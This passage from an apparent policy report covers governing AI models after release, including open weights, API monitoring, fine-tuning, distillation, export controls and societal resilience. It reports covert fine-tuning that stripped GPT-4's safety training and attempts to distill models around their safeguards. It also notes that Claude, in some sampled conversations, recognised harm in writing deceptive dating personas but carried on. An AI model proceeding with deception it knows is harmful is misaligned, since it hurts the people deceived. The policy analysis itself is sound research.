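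In NIST's comparison, GLM-5.2 scored 24% on a test of building exploits, and Kimi K3 scored 32% a month later. In a simulated attack on a company, GLM-5.2 reached step 11 of 32 on average and Kimi K3 reached step 17. Moonshot, Kimi K3's developer, could fairly have called it a modest advance on what was already available. The next developer could then say the same of its own model compared with Kimi K3, so the most careless publisher sets the baseline for everyone else.

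Regulators could compare each new model with a fixed starting point as well as with the latest release. If open models had doubled an attacker's chance of success since January, for example, the next one would need a fuller review even if it added little by itself. Regulators would also need to set a level of ability that no developer should be the first to release. Neither rule would undo earlier releases, and a developer could fairly complain that it was being penalized for its rivals' decisions.

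### Testing and staging a release

A developer loses full control of a model when it publishes the weights, so the best time to test the model is just before publication. Governments have done this at least once. Moonshot put Kimi K3 online on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. AISI and CAISI released a joint assessment on 23 July. They ran only some of their hacking tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model, and they had no power to delay publication.

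A test for an open release should differ from a test for an API. Anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without the developer's filters and account checks, and can train away its refusals, so testers should measure what the model can do without these safeguards. They also need to consider what people might do with it a year later, using better tools. A model could reasonably be sold through an API even if it fails the test for open release.

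Developers can also stage the release by giving a small group access before publishing the weights. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August but held back the weights for two weeks, while selected security partners used the model in controlled environments. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai then published the weights under the MIT licence, a standard software licence that lets people do almost anything with them.

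Two weeks gave the partners little time. In the earlier example, even the faster group of hospitals would have repaired only about 13% of the flaws in that time. CAISI published its own assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September, about three weeks after the delay ended. A stage of several months would be more useful, but a developer that waits that long risks a competitor publishing first. A government that wants longer stages may have to require them of every developer it can reach.

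### Exempting or burdening open developers

Article 53 of the EU AI Act exempts developers from its documentation duties if they publish a model's weights and let people use, change and share the model freely. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content used for training. The exemption does not cover the most powerful models, which the Act classifies as having systemic risk.

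That arrangement makes sense, because openness reduces the need for documentation but does not make a dangerous ability safer. But the arrangement leaves developers with an awkward duty to reduce risks after release, when they can no longer change the copies people have.

California's SB 53 makes no exception for open models, but its thresholds may exclude their leading publishers. Investors valued Z.ai at $65 billion in July, but CAISI reports that its revenue was $105 million in 2025 and has doubled every year since 2022. At that rate, Z.ai would not pass the law's $500 million revenue threshold until 2028, so the duties for large developers could not apply to it before 2029. Its GLM-5.3 model may also fall below the frontier-model threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Even if the model used all its parameters for every token, it would need about 52 trillion tokens of pre-training to reach that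 threshold.

The federal government has no rule on publishing weights. The White House's voluntary framework does not cover open models so far, according to The Next Web. Hedlin wants the United States to make developing safer open models a national priority. This would give users an alternative to Chinese models, and American developers could try filtering their training data at a larger scale. Criminals could still choose less safe models.

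### Hosts, cloud companies and chips

Governments can also regulate the companies that help people find and run open models. A hosting site such as Hugging Face could refuse to carry a model that failed a test. Casual users would find the model harder to get, but determined ones could share copies privately, as people did with Meta's leaked Llama weights.

Cloud companies have more influence over large models. GLM-5.3's 320 billion parameters take up about 320 gigabytes at one byte each, far more than an ordinary graphics card can hold, so many users have to rent servers. A law could require cloud companies to identify customers who rent a lot of computing power and to close accounts used for attacks. The law would not affect a well-funded group with its own servers. Its benefit also may not last, since Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware caught up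 with the frontier within a year.

Chip controls act earlier, by making the model harder to train. Stout calls them "expensive speed bumps" and cites research on an American export rule from 2007. The rule reduced Chinese imports of the targeted goods at first, but the affected companies then spent more on research and filed more patents in the same technologies. Smuggling is another problem. The White House alleged in July that Moonshot had used export-controlled Nvidia servers through Thailand. The controls can still be worth having if they add a few months to the gap and defenders use that time.

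### Where export controls can work

In January 2025 the Biden administration introduced export controls on the weights of the most advanced closed models. An article in Just Security notes that the rule deliberately excluded open models. The article argues that controls on open models are too porous to work and recommends choosing how to release each model according to its risks. In May 2025 the Trump administration abandoned the rule before companies had to comply.

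Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still help, but only at the right chokepoints, because developers lose control of the weights once they publish them. An order like the one against Fable and Mythos would have changed nothing for people who had already downloaded GLM-5.3. Governments can still restrict unpublished weights, the chips used for training, and the services through which people run or copy models.

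Stout explains that American export rules generally do not cover freely published software. Putting a Chinese developer on the Entity List, which restricts what American companies may supply to it, would not stop an American from downloading its model. The president could try to ban a model under emergency economic powers, but the statute exempts "informational materials", and courts used that exemption to block parts of the 2020 restrictions on TikTok. Stout thinks restrictions on services and transactions, such as a ban on government purchases, are most likely to survive in court.

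Stout opposes most restrictions on open models and recommends that AI companies guard their APIs better against copying and misuse. This would slow some open developers, but it would not help with a dangerous model that a developer had trained independently and published.

### Free speech and the Supreme Court

A law requiring American developers to get a licence before publishing weights would raise a constitutional question, because the First Amendment strongly disfavours requiring government permission for speech. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech at all. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court ruled that the First Amendment protects computer source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. Weights are harder to classify because nobody can read billions of numbers as an argument,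 yet researchers publish them so that others can study and build on the work.

Vagle recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system without waiting for the courts to decide. The Supreme Court described such protections in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), which required film censors to decide quickly, go to court to block a film and prove that the law did not protect it. For model weights, similar protections would mean a short government review, published criteria and a prompt hearing where officials would have to show why publication was dangerous.

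These protections would also answer some of the complaints about secret decisions on closed models, but they would be hard to combine with a slow investigation. If it took four months to test how useful the model would be to a bioweapons team, the government might have to persuade a judge with incomplete evidence or allow a release that it could not reverse.

Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, concludes that a series of Supreme Court rulings has left the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open weights. The Court has limited what agencies can do with old laws. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), it required clear permission from Congress for agency decisions of vast economic and political importance, and in *Loper Bright* (2024), it told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes. An agency that tried to license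 weights under an export law written for physical goods and technical data would invite challenges on both grounds. A new statute would remove much of that difficulty but would still have to satisfy the First Amendment.

Even a licensing law that survived every challenge would mainly bind developers in the United States. Moonshot and Z.ai could keep publishing models from China, and an American company waiting for its licence would be competing with models its customers could already download.

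## Models offered through an API: use, modification and copying after release

A developer that sells a model through an API keeps some control over it after release. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) lists what the developer can do: monitor how people use the model, limit the rate of requests, cut off accounts, update the safeguards, investigate abuse and discontinue the model. Anthropic used this control when it withdrew Fable in June 2026.

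This control is limited because the provider sees only the requests that reach its own computers and has to guess who sent them and why. Once customers receive an answer, they can build it into other software or use it to train a rival model.

### What providers catch

According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, the company's investigators learn of suspicious activity from detection tools, partners and public sources. They work out what the user was doing and, where the evidence allows, who the user was. They then ban the accounts and use what they learned to improve the safeguards.

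Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) analysed 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. About two-thirds used AI to prepare for attacks, for example by writing malware, and 6.5% used it to move through a network they had already entered. Anthropic's scoring system rated 33% of the users as medium risk or higher in the first six months and 56% in the next six.

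The rise is worrying, but these were only the bans that Anthropic could document in enough detail, and that selection may have changed over the year. A count of bans also leaves out everyone the provider missed. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) counts more than 40 networks that the company had disrupted and reported since February 2024, and this figure has the same limitation.

OpenAI wrote in that October 2025 report that such users were adding AI to old methods to work faster, and were not gaining new offensive abilities. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published eleven months later, describes individuals running campaigns against many victims, work that would have needed a skilled team a year earlier. Both companies may have been right at the time, because the models improved a great deal in between.

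Anthropic found no use of Fable or Mythos for malicious hacking in the period the September report covers, and it credits the models' stronger safeguards. This is plausible, but the company would have reported the same thing if its monitors had missed such use.

### Where a provider loses sight of its users

When Anthropic sees signs that someone is reselling access or connecting from a country it does not serve, such as China, Russia or Iran, it can require proof of identity and ban anyone who fails to give it. An identity check shows who opened an account, but someone else may be using it. In one case Anthropic describes, criminals stole a legitimate business's API key and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations, so a check on the account would have identified the business rather than the criminals.

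Resellers cause a similar problem by passing many people's requests through their own accounts. One account served more than a dozen unrelated customers and exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. If Anthropic bans a reseller, all of the reseller's customers lose access, but Anthropic does not learn who they are, and they can look for another reseller.

A developer often can't tell from the content of a request whether it is harmful. Anthropic found researchers in state-supported programmes abroad using Claude to study toxins, in work that could lead to a painkiller or a poison. Its biology filter is designed to keep novices away from known weapons, so it let most of the work through, as intended. Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026 because the users were in a country it does not serve.

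A user's location is a poor guide to their purpose. In a 30-day search for activity linked to institutions of hostile states, Anthropic found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. The company concludes that it can safely offer the most advanced biological abilities only to users it has vetted. Vetting would exclude some honest scientists, but fewer than a filter that blocked everything with a possible harmful use.

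A user can also divide a harmful project so that each part looks harmless. A studio in China built more than 20 dating apps and told customers that everyone on them was human. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic counted more than 4,700 AI personas in conversation with at least 25,000 people. Claude wrote about 2.36 million messages for the personas, while other companies' models edited pictures and suggested replies for paid workers. Claude's instructions resembled those of an ordinary companion app, and the payments did not appear in any conversation. In a few of the conversations Anthropic sampled, Claude noted the harm in its reasoning but carried on.

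No single provider saw the whole operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) similarly reports that a Chinese influence operator used more than one AI model. Providers can partly make up for this by sharing what they find. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a Cambodian fraud network that the company began investigating after a tip from WhatsApp. Such sharing is mostly voluntary, and under the American state laws on incidents, reports go to officials, not to other providers. More monitoring also means storing more of what honest customers write.

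### Ability that grows outside the model

A customer can make a model more capable after release without changing its weights. Goemans and colleagues call such improvements "non-model gains" and distinguish three sources.

Inference gain comes from using more computing on each task. Goemans and colleagues cite DeepSeek's report that its V3.2 model beat Google's generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times more tokens. They also cite a model with only 4 billion parameters that matched OpenAI's o3-mini using a new technique for applying extra computing.

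Adding tools and software around a model can make the resulting system more capable. Google DeepMind's Big Sleep, which combined a language model with a code browser and a debugger, was the first AI agent of its kind to find a previously unknown security flaw. Researchers measure such gains by estimating how much extra training compute would have produced the same improvement on a benchmark. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) cites a study of techniques applied after training, including fine-tuning, in which most techniques were equivalent to increasing training compute more than fivefold, and many were equivalent to increasing it more than twentyfold.

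Among the hackers Anthropic banned, the least skilled used about 16 attack techniques and the most skilled about 20, so the number of techniques was a poor guide to how dangerous a user was. The most dangerous users stood out because they had built software that let the model carry out several stages of an attack with little human help. Such software is much cheaper to build than a frontier model, and anyone can copy it once its design is public.

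Asset gain comes from special data or equipment that the developer and its testers don't have. A security agency could, for example, combine a model with its own collection of undisclosed software flaws. Outsiders can't measure what that would add, but Goemans and colleagues cite research in which specialised data improved performance as much as a thousandfold increase in training compute would. With a gain that large, a model trained with 10²³ FLOP, the EU's threshold for a general-purpose model, could do a particular task as well as one trained with 10²⁶, California's threshold for a frontier model. Good data can make such a gain possible, but it shouldn't be taken as typical.

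These gains are why a test at release can understate what a model will later do. Suppose a model succeeds at a hacking task once in 50 attempts, and the testers allow it five attempts. A year later a customer has better software, which raises the success rate to one in ten, and can afford 30 attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is

at release: 1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 10%

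a year later: 1 − 0.9³⁰ ≈ 96%

New software built around a model after release can make it more capable than it was in testing, even though its weights are the same. Better elicitation before release would narrow this difference, but testers can't try software that nobody has written yet.

Goemans and colleagues discuss the objection that the base model still limits what extra software or computing can achieve. Engineers built Big Sleep and other well-known examples on models at or near the frontier. Results on AISI's hardest network also support the objection, since GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt and its successors succeeded. Goemans and colleagues accept that the model matters, but reply that more people can do dangerous things as widely available models improve, even if the most capable systems still depend on frontier models.

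Nine of the paper's eleven authors work at Google DeepMind, which might benefit if regulators moved some duties from developers to other companies. However, the paper recommends additional rules for those companies without calling for lighter rules for developers. It also recommends that developers keep testing models after release and estimate what an attacker with given resources could achieve in a given time, because the absolute limit of a model's capabilities is hard to find. Repeated testing is particularly useful for a model behind an API, because the provider can still restrict the model if a test reveals a problem.

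### Who answers for a modified model

Some providers also let customers fine-tune a model through the API, which changes its behaviour while the weights stay with the provider. Williams and colleagues describe a study in which researchers covertly fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4 this way so that it would follow harmful instructions. In another study, fine-tuning on harmless data unintentionally weakened models' safety training. Toh and Jain argue that a provider can detect and undo such changes. The GPT-4 study suggests that detection is less certain than they imply, but a provider that does detect a change can withdraw the modified model.

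If a modified model helps someone cause harm, the law could hold responsible the original developer, the firm that modified it, or both. The EU's usual test is whether the modifier used more than a third of the original model's compute. Williams and colleagues note that, either way, the EU's AI Act requires the original developer to share information with firms that build on its model.

Few modifiers will come near that threshold. Williams and colleagues report that fine-tuning typically costs less than 1% as much as the original training. If compute is roughly proportional to cost, fine-tuning typically uses less than a thirtieth of the compute set by the EU's threshold. Tools and software added around a model involve no training, so they don't count toward the threshold.

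The EU has a practical reason not to regulate most companies and people who modify AI models. Williams and colleagues cite a count of more than 900,000 models on Hugging Face, many of them apparently modified versions of others. The number of organisations using Microsoft's service for running and adapting OpenAI's models grew from about 1,000 to more than 18,000 during 2023. No regulator could review so many, and the cost of complying would burden small firms most.

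Williams and colleagues analyse three alternatives, which a legislature could also combine:

| Approach | Who answers | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU compute test | The modifier above one-third of the original compute, otherwise the original developer | Most firms know at once that they are exempt | Misses cheap changes that remove safeguards |
| Duties on modifiers | The firm that makes a risky change | The regulator can act against the firm responsible | Modifiers are numerous and may not understand the risk |
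| Duties on the original developer | The company that built the model | Few companies to supervise, and many already monitor customers | It cannot foresee every change and may forbid useful ones |
| Negligence law and voluntary guidance | Whoever failed to take reasonable care | Needs no new regulatory system | Courts act after the harm, and victims may struggle to prove fault |

Williams and colleagues recommend starting with voluntary guidance and a legal duty on original developers to consider how others might modify their models. Governments should then watch for harm from modified models before regulating those who modify them. If such regulation becomes necessary, they suggest covering a firm that knowingly makes a significant change to a regulated model's safeguards, or that has other reasons to believe its changes created an unacceptable risk, such as a warning from the original developer.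 The firm would have to register with the authorities and show either that it had not raised the risk too far or that it had dealt with the increase.

Suppose one company uses 40% of a model's original training compute to train it further on harmless medical records, and another spends $200 removing its refusals. The EU's test covers only the medical company. The proposal by Williams and colleagues would cover the second company, but probably not the medical one unless regulators treated heavy compute use as a warning sign. A criminal wouldn't register under either rule, but a regulator could act against a company that openly sold a model without safeguards.

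There are good reasons to hold both the provider of a model and the customer that fine-tunes it responsible for what each controls. When a customer fine-tunes through an API, the provider can check the training data and test the result, while the customer knows what the model is for. If only the original developer had duties, it could set up a subsidiary to train the model on data that the law barred the developer itself from using.

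Williams and colleagues found verified cases of harm from modified models "surprisingly scarce", partly because harm is hard to trace to a modification. This scarcity is a reason not to burden every firm that fine-tunes a model, but a weaker reason to delay a narrow rule against deliberately removing safeguards, since few honest firms would need to remove them.

### Distillation

In distillation, a company trains its own "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher". The teacher's reasoning is especially valuable because it lets the student learn the method as well as the answer.

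A Reuters investigation, published by AsiaOne as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), gives an early example. In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them and assembled 10,750 training examples in two languages. They used these to further train one of Alibaba's Qwen models. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the method is attractive because developers can reuse the answer to one expensive query.

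Distillation is legal in itself, and companies commonly use it to make smaller versions of their own models. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers from using their models' answers to build competing models. A customer who does so may be breaking a contract, and one who uses stolen cards or API keys to get the answers is also committing fraud.

On 8 September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai) of distilling American models on a large scale. According to MeriTalk, the agencies said the companies had extracted billions of tokens over millions of interactions since at least late 2024. The targets included versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and xAI's Grok.

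Anthropic published more detailed figures the same month for campaigns that it attributes to Chinese companies:

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Daily average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | More than 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | More than 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | More than 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Z.ai | 17 days in June and July | More than 3.4 million | 200,000 |
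| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | More than 400,000 | 20,000 |

These campaigns add up to about 190 million exchanges. In February Anthropic had accused three Chinese companies of more than 16 million exchanges, according to a memo from Fudan University (2026). The totals cover different companies and periods, and Anthropic may have become better at finding distillation, so the difference doesn't show that distillation grew twelvefold.

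The totals don't measure how much the Chinese models learned either, because some of the exchanges served paying customers. Anthropic reports that in one ten-day period Moonshot passed almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude, presented the answers as coming from its Kimi model, and kept at least some of the exchanges for training. Anthropic competes with all these companies, and outsiders can't check its attributions, though the American agencies named five of the seven companies it accused.

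Providers struggle to stop distillation for the same reasons they struggle to stop other misuse. When Anthropic banned a group of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts that it attributes to Alibaba, the traffic quickly moved to another group. SenseTime bought records of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors, so Anthropic had no SenseTime account to ban for those exchanges.

Strong safeguards on one model can also lead developers to copy another instead. Anthropic reports that Z.ai tried to copy Fable's hacking skills before releasing GLM-5.3 but gave up because of the safeguards. Z.ai's staff then turned to Anthropic's older Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model, which they judged to be less well protected. A common minimum standard for American providers would make this kind of switching harder.

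Anthropic now has Claude summarise its reasoning, which makes the records less useful for training a rival model. The summaries also give honest customers less to look at when they want to check how Claude reached an answer.

Distillation makes developer duties less effective because the teacher's safeguards do not carry over to the student. Anthropic says its own research found that a distilled model can help with dangerous biology or hacking even when the copied exchanges contain little about either. California's incident law would not ordinarily require a developer to report the copying, because its theft clause covers only a model's weights.

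### How much of the narrowed gap distillation explains

An American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. CyberScoop reported that the security agencies called it "the core—not merely a supplement" of the Chinese companies' development strategy.

Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, telling Reuters that distillation was one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. In written testimony to a congressional committee in April, Kyle Chan called the campaigns serious but said that distillation improves a model only to a limited extent. Chan also pointed to Chinese developers' published innovations, which American researchers recognise. Just Security quoted Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike, as calling theft through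 distillation "part of the reason" for China's rapid progress.

At talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique, according to a US official who spoke to Reuters. They said they were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property, but made no concrete commitments. The same month, China's commerce ministry said that many American companies had distilled Chinese models (CNA, *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples*, 2026). After the September accusation, the ministry called the American claims groundless and threatened countermeasures if Washington used them to suppress Chinese companies (Chen and Li, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, 2026).

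The White House also defends ordinary distillation, so the two governments agree on more than their statements suggest. In July Michael Kratsios, President Trump's technology adviser, said that distillation plays "a vital role" in open innovation and objected only to covert copying on an industrial scale, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). The administration accused Moonshot of copying Fable in that way. Most of the relayed Moonshot traffic described in Anthropic's September report went to Opus models, so the report offers little support for the charge about Fable.

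The public evidence shows that large-scale copying took place, but not how much better it made the Chinese models. Measuring that would require training the same model with and without the copied answers, and only the companies have the data. Outsiders could learn something from whether the gap widens as American providers get better at blocking distillation. AISI judged that the gap in hacking had held roughly steady between July and December. That period is too early to test this, because Moonshot could have trained the model it published in November on answers collected months before.

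## Measures that do not depend on the developer

A government that cannot reach a model's developer can still regulate the organisations that use the model and the companies that rent out computing power. It can also help likely targets, such as hospitals, protect themselves, and make agreements with governments that have authority over developers.

| Gap in developer duties | Other measure | Who would act | Evidence that it works |
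|---|---|---|---|
| Customers add tools or retrain a model after release | Duties on deployers | Sector regulators, such as bank supervisors | Little so far for AI |
| Criminals run a downloaded or distilled model | Checks on cloud customers and chip buyers | Cloud companies and chip sellers, if a law requires it | Almost none for cloud checks |
| A dangerous model becomes available despite the rules | Early access for defenders, software repair, DNA screening | Software maintainers, infrastructure operators, DNA suppliers | Defenders find many flaws but repair them slowly |
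| The developer is in another country | Agreements on testing and verification | Governments | A few joint tests between allies |

### Avoiding, defending against and remedying harm

Bernardi and colleagues divide adaptation, their term for reducing harm without changing the models, into avoidance, defence and remedy. Avoidance makes a harmful use harder or less appealing to attempt, for example through a credible threat of prosecution. Defence lowers the chance that an attempt succeeds, and remedy limits the damage if it does. Against a cyberattack on a power grid, avoidance might be an agreement between countries to prosecute the attackers, defence might be AI that finds and repairs flaws, and remedy might be backup power for hospitals.

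The effects of avoidance, defence and remedy multiply. Suppose criminals would attack a country's hospitals 100 times a year, a fifth of the attacks would succeed, and each success would cost £5 million, for a total of £100 million. If avoidance reduces the number of attacks, defence the success rate, and remedy the cost of each success, each by 30%, the total falls to about £34 million, so none of the three has to be very effective. But a hospital that keeps its backups on the same network as its records could lose both in one attack, and losses would then be higher than this estimate.

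### Duties on deployers and professional users

Suppose a water company lets an AI agent adjust its pumps. The model's developer doesn't know which valves the agent can open, but the company does. A regulator could require the company to limit what the agent can change, keep logs, name someone who can stop the agent, and show that staff can run the plant without it. Licensing bodies already hold professionals such as doctors and engineers responsible for their decisions, so they could set similar rules for how those professionals use AI.

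The need for such measures is growing. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn in *Load-Bearing* that operators of American critical infrastructure are adopting AI faster than anyone can guard against the risks. A duty to keep a fallback would also help when a model becomes unavailable. Woodward and Rogoyski note that when Anthropic withdrew models in June, businesses that had built them into their work stopped mid-task.

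Goemans and colleagues would place some responsibility on firms whose tools make a model much more capable, such as the maker of an advanced coding agent. Those firms could test their products and add safeguards, much as developers do. Product liability, data protection and sector rules often require some of this already. It is hard to identify these few firms among the many that build on models.

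Lawmakers often turn to human approval of important decisions, but it is a weak safeguard on its own. Bengio and colleagues report that people tend to trust AI systems more than they should, and some decisions happen too fast for anyone to review. Limits on what an AI agent can do still work when its supervisor is tired, but neither these limits nor approval requirements affect a criminal using a downloaded model.

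### Checks at cloud and chip suppliers

Many people who run a very large downloaded model have to rent servers, so a cloud company may be the last business able to notice someone preparing an attack. Goemans and colleagues consider whether cloud companies could verify customers' identities, scan some of their activity for signs of misuse, or look for unusual surges in their computing use.

Each check on cloud customers has problems. Critics have argued that identity checks conflict with privacy rules. Scanning is feasible when the cloud company serves the model, but much harder when a customer rents bare hardware and runs a private copy. A surge in computing may not stand out, because honest customers also run heavy jobs.

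Goemans and colleagues think the checks look most promising in combination. Suppose a cloud company has 100,000 honest customers, its content scan wrongly flags 1% of them and its computing alarm wrongly flags 2%. Acting on the scan alone would mean investigating 1,000 innocent customers, and acting on the alarm alone would mean investigating 2,000. If the errors are independent, only 20 customers would trigger both. In practice, a security firm that searches software for flaws might well trigger both, so the company would also need to know which customers have a legitimate reason for such work. Nobody has yet studied in depth whether these checks are legally, technically and commercially feasible.

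A chip seller can act earlier but knows less, because it can find out who is buying but not what the buyer will compute. A rule the Biden administration issued in January 2025 would have capped most countries' imports of computing power and given 18 close allies preferential access. It was abandoned before it took full effect, so it offers no evidence on whether such caps work.

### Thirty days' head start for defenders

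Suppose a developer gives a new model to selected defenders on 1 March and to everyone else on 31 March. The trusted-partner scheme in the June 2026 executive order is meant to create this kind of head start. On the first day, a defender uses the model to find a serious flaw in an open-source program that runs on hospital servers.

| Dates | What has to happen | Basis for the timing |
|---|---|---|
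| 1 to 5 March | Defenders confirm the flaw and report it | Assumption |
| 5 to 19 March | The program's maintainers write and publish a repair | Reported average of two weeks for a serious flaw |
| 19 to 31 March | Hospitals install the repair | The 12 days that remain |

If each hospital installs updates once a month, on evenly spread dates, about 40% will have the repair when the public gets the model. The other 60% will be exposed, and attackers can study the published repair to locate the flaw. The 30 days are also short by industry standards, since finders usually keep a new flaw private for 90 days, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic: Claude Mythos identified 10,000+ software flaws*.

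That example assumes one flaw and a quick repair. Project Glasswing, the programme through which Anthropic has given defenders early access to its Mythos models since April 2026, shows what happens when there are thousands of flaws. *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach* (Davison, 2026) reports that the programme began with about 50 partners. Anthropic also scans open-source software itself, and figures for that work are public. The May figures come from eWeek's *Anthropic Mythos Finds 23,019 Vulnerability Candidates as Patching Lags*. For November, the numbers of reports and repairs come from Anthropic's disclosure dashboard (Anthropic, 2026), and the number of candidates comes from the security company VulnCheck.

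| Open-source flaws | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be repaired | 97 | 629 |

Between those dates, maintainers received an average of about 640 reports every 30 days and completed about 97 repairs. By November they had repaired 12% of the flaws reported to them. Anthropic counts a flaw as repaired when the maintainers publish the fix, so the flaw may remain on the machines of users who have not installed it.

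VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) is harsher, counting only 217 repairs in Anthropic's public ledger, with 15 added in two months while the list of findings grew by nearly 12,000. Comparing repairs with all 37,966 findings is unfair, though, because that total includes candidates, which Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines as everything the model suspected before anyone checked. Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026) adds that the public figures omit flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco quietly repair in their own products. The omitted flaws may be numerous, since The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) puts the flaws verified under Glasswing at 129,000 or more.

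Repair is the bottleneck, even by Anthropic's own figures. Techzine's *Anthropic's Mythos finds 10,000 critical software flaws* reports that some maintainers asked the company to slow down. Anthropic's *An opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that people had been able to review only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidate flaws. The company now sends unreviewed reports to projects that volunteer to receive them, which is faster but leaves the checking to maintainers. According to VulnCheck, the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of the first 34 published reports as not being vulnerabilities and confirmed six as minor. Paying more people to check and repair flaws would probably do more to make a 30-day head start useful than a better model for finding them would.

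Hospitals still waiting for a repair on 31 March can take the vulnerable server off the internet or separate it from the rest of the network, which is also defence. For remedy, they can practise restoring patients' records from backups that an intruder cannot reach. A hospital could take these steps in 30 days. Police can contribute to avoidance by tracing and prosecuting attackers.

There is some direct evidence that AI helps defenders. Woodward and Rogoyski report that in July 2025 Google's Big Sleep agent found a critical flaw in the SQLite database that only attackers had known about, in time for it to be fixed. They also cite an IBM study in which organisations that used AI extensively in security had breaches costing over $2 million less on average, though those organisations may have had better security to begin with.

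Woodward and Rogoyski warn that poorly funded bodies with old systems cannot easily adopt AI defences. Anthropic has since widened access through a programme with 11 firms that brings Claude to the defenders of industrial systems (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers*). A small clinic would probably still need a government or a supplier to do the work for it.

### Screening DNA orders

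Someone who wants to build a virus from its genetic sequence needs the DNA, and many laboratories order theirs from specialist companies. Before synthesizing the DNA, a company can compare the order with known dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. These checks work the same way whether the customer used an American AI model, a downloaded one or a textbook.

Goemans and colleagues note that the US government's AI Action Plan requires federally funded researchers to use suppliers with robust screening. That gives suppliers a commercial reason to screen, but a buyer without federal money can still use a supplier that doesn't. A law requiring every supplier to screen would close this gap within one country, but not abroad. A buyer might also split an order among several suppliers, so they would need a way to compare suspicious orders.

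Bengio and colleagues include DNA screening among their examples of resilience, alongside early detection of outbreaks and stockpiles of vaccines. The examples come from experience with dangers that did not involve AI, and there is little evidence of how well any of them works against AI-assisted attacks. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan recommend testing such controls by having trusted experts try to get past them.

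### Agreements between states

Governments could agree that each country that develops frontier models will test them and let others check the results. An inspector could check a test by repeating part of it on the model that customers use. Checking a limit on training would be harder, because chip records can expose a false figure for a declared run but not a run in an undeclared data centre.

Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that controls on the spread of AI can work. Nuclear controls took a treaty, an international inspectorate and decades of diplomacy, and they were enforceable partly because enriched uranium is hard to obtain. They argue that AI has no equivalent barrier, because its core techniques are well known and rivals can catch up within months. They may overstate the difference for the newest models, since training one still takes enormous numbers of chips in a few places. But inspecting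 those places would become less useful as models with the same abilities became cheaper to train, so an agreement would need regular updating.

During the Cold War, Western countries coordinated their restrictions on technology exports to the Soviet bloc through a committee known as COCOM. This is a more limited precedent because it is evidence that allies can agree on what to withhold from a rival, but not that rivals will open their laboratories to each other.

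An agreement to share information about incidents would require less of the parties. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes shared incident reporting as a mutual interest of countries and companies, and compares it to competing aircraft manufacturers pooling accident data. The agreement could require a government that learns of an incident to warn the country where it happened. Australia might then have heard about the Medicare breach sooner, if OpenAI had told an American authority. Britain's planned G20 talks could begin with such an agreement.

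### A neglected and largely untested defence

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks and argue that it "must become central". They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, which makes it risky to depend on controlling them.

In the Knight essay, Kapoor and Narayanan explain the neglect of resilience mainly by the way governments work. Resilience needs legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, while a president can restrict a few companies with one order. Bengio and colleagues argue that because the benefits of resilience are spread across society, each organisation has too little incentive to pay for it. Some funding may now follow, as the OpenAI Foundation has pledged $25 billion to causes that include AI resilience.

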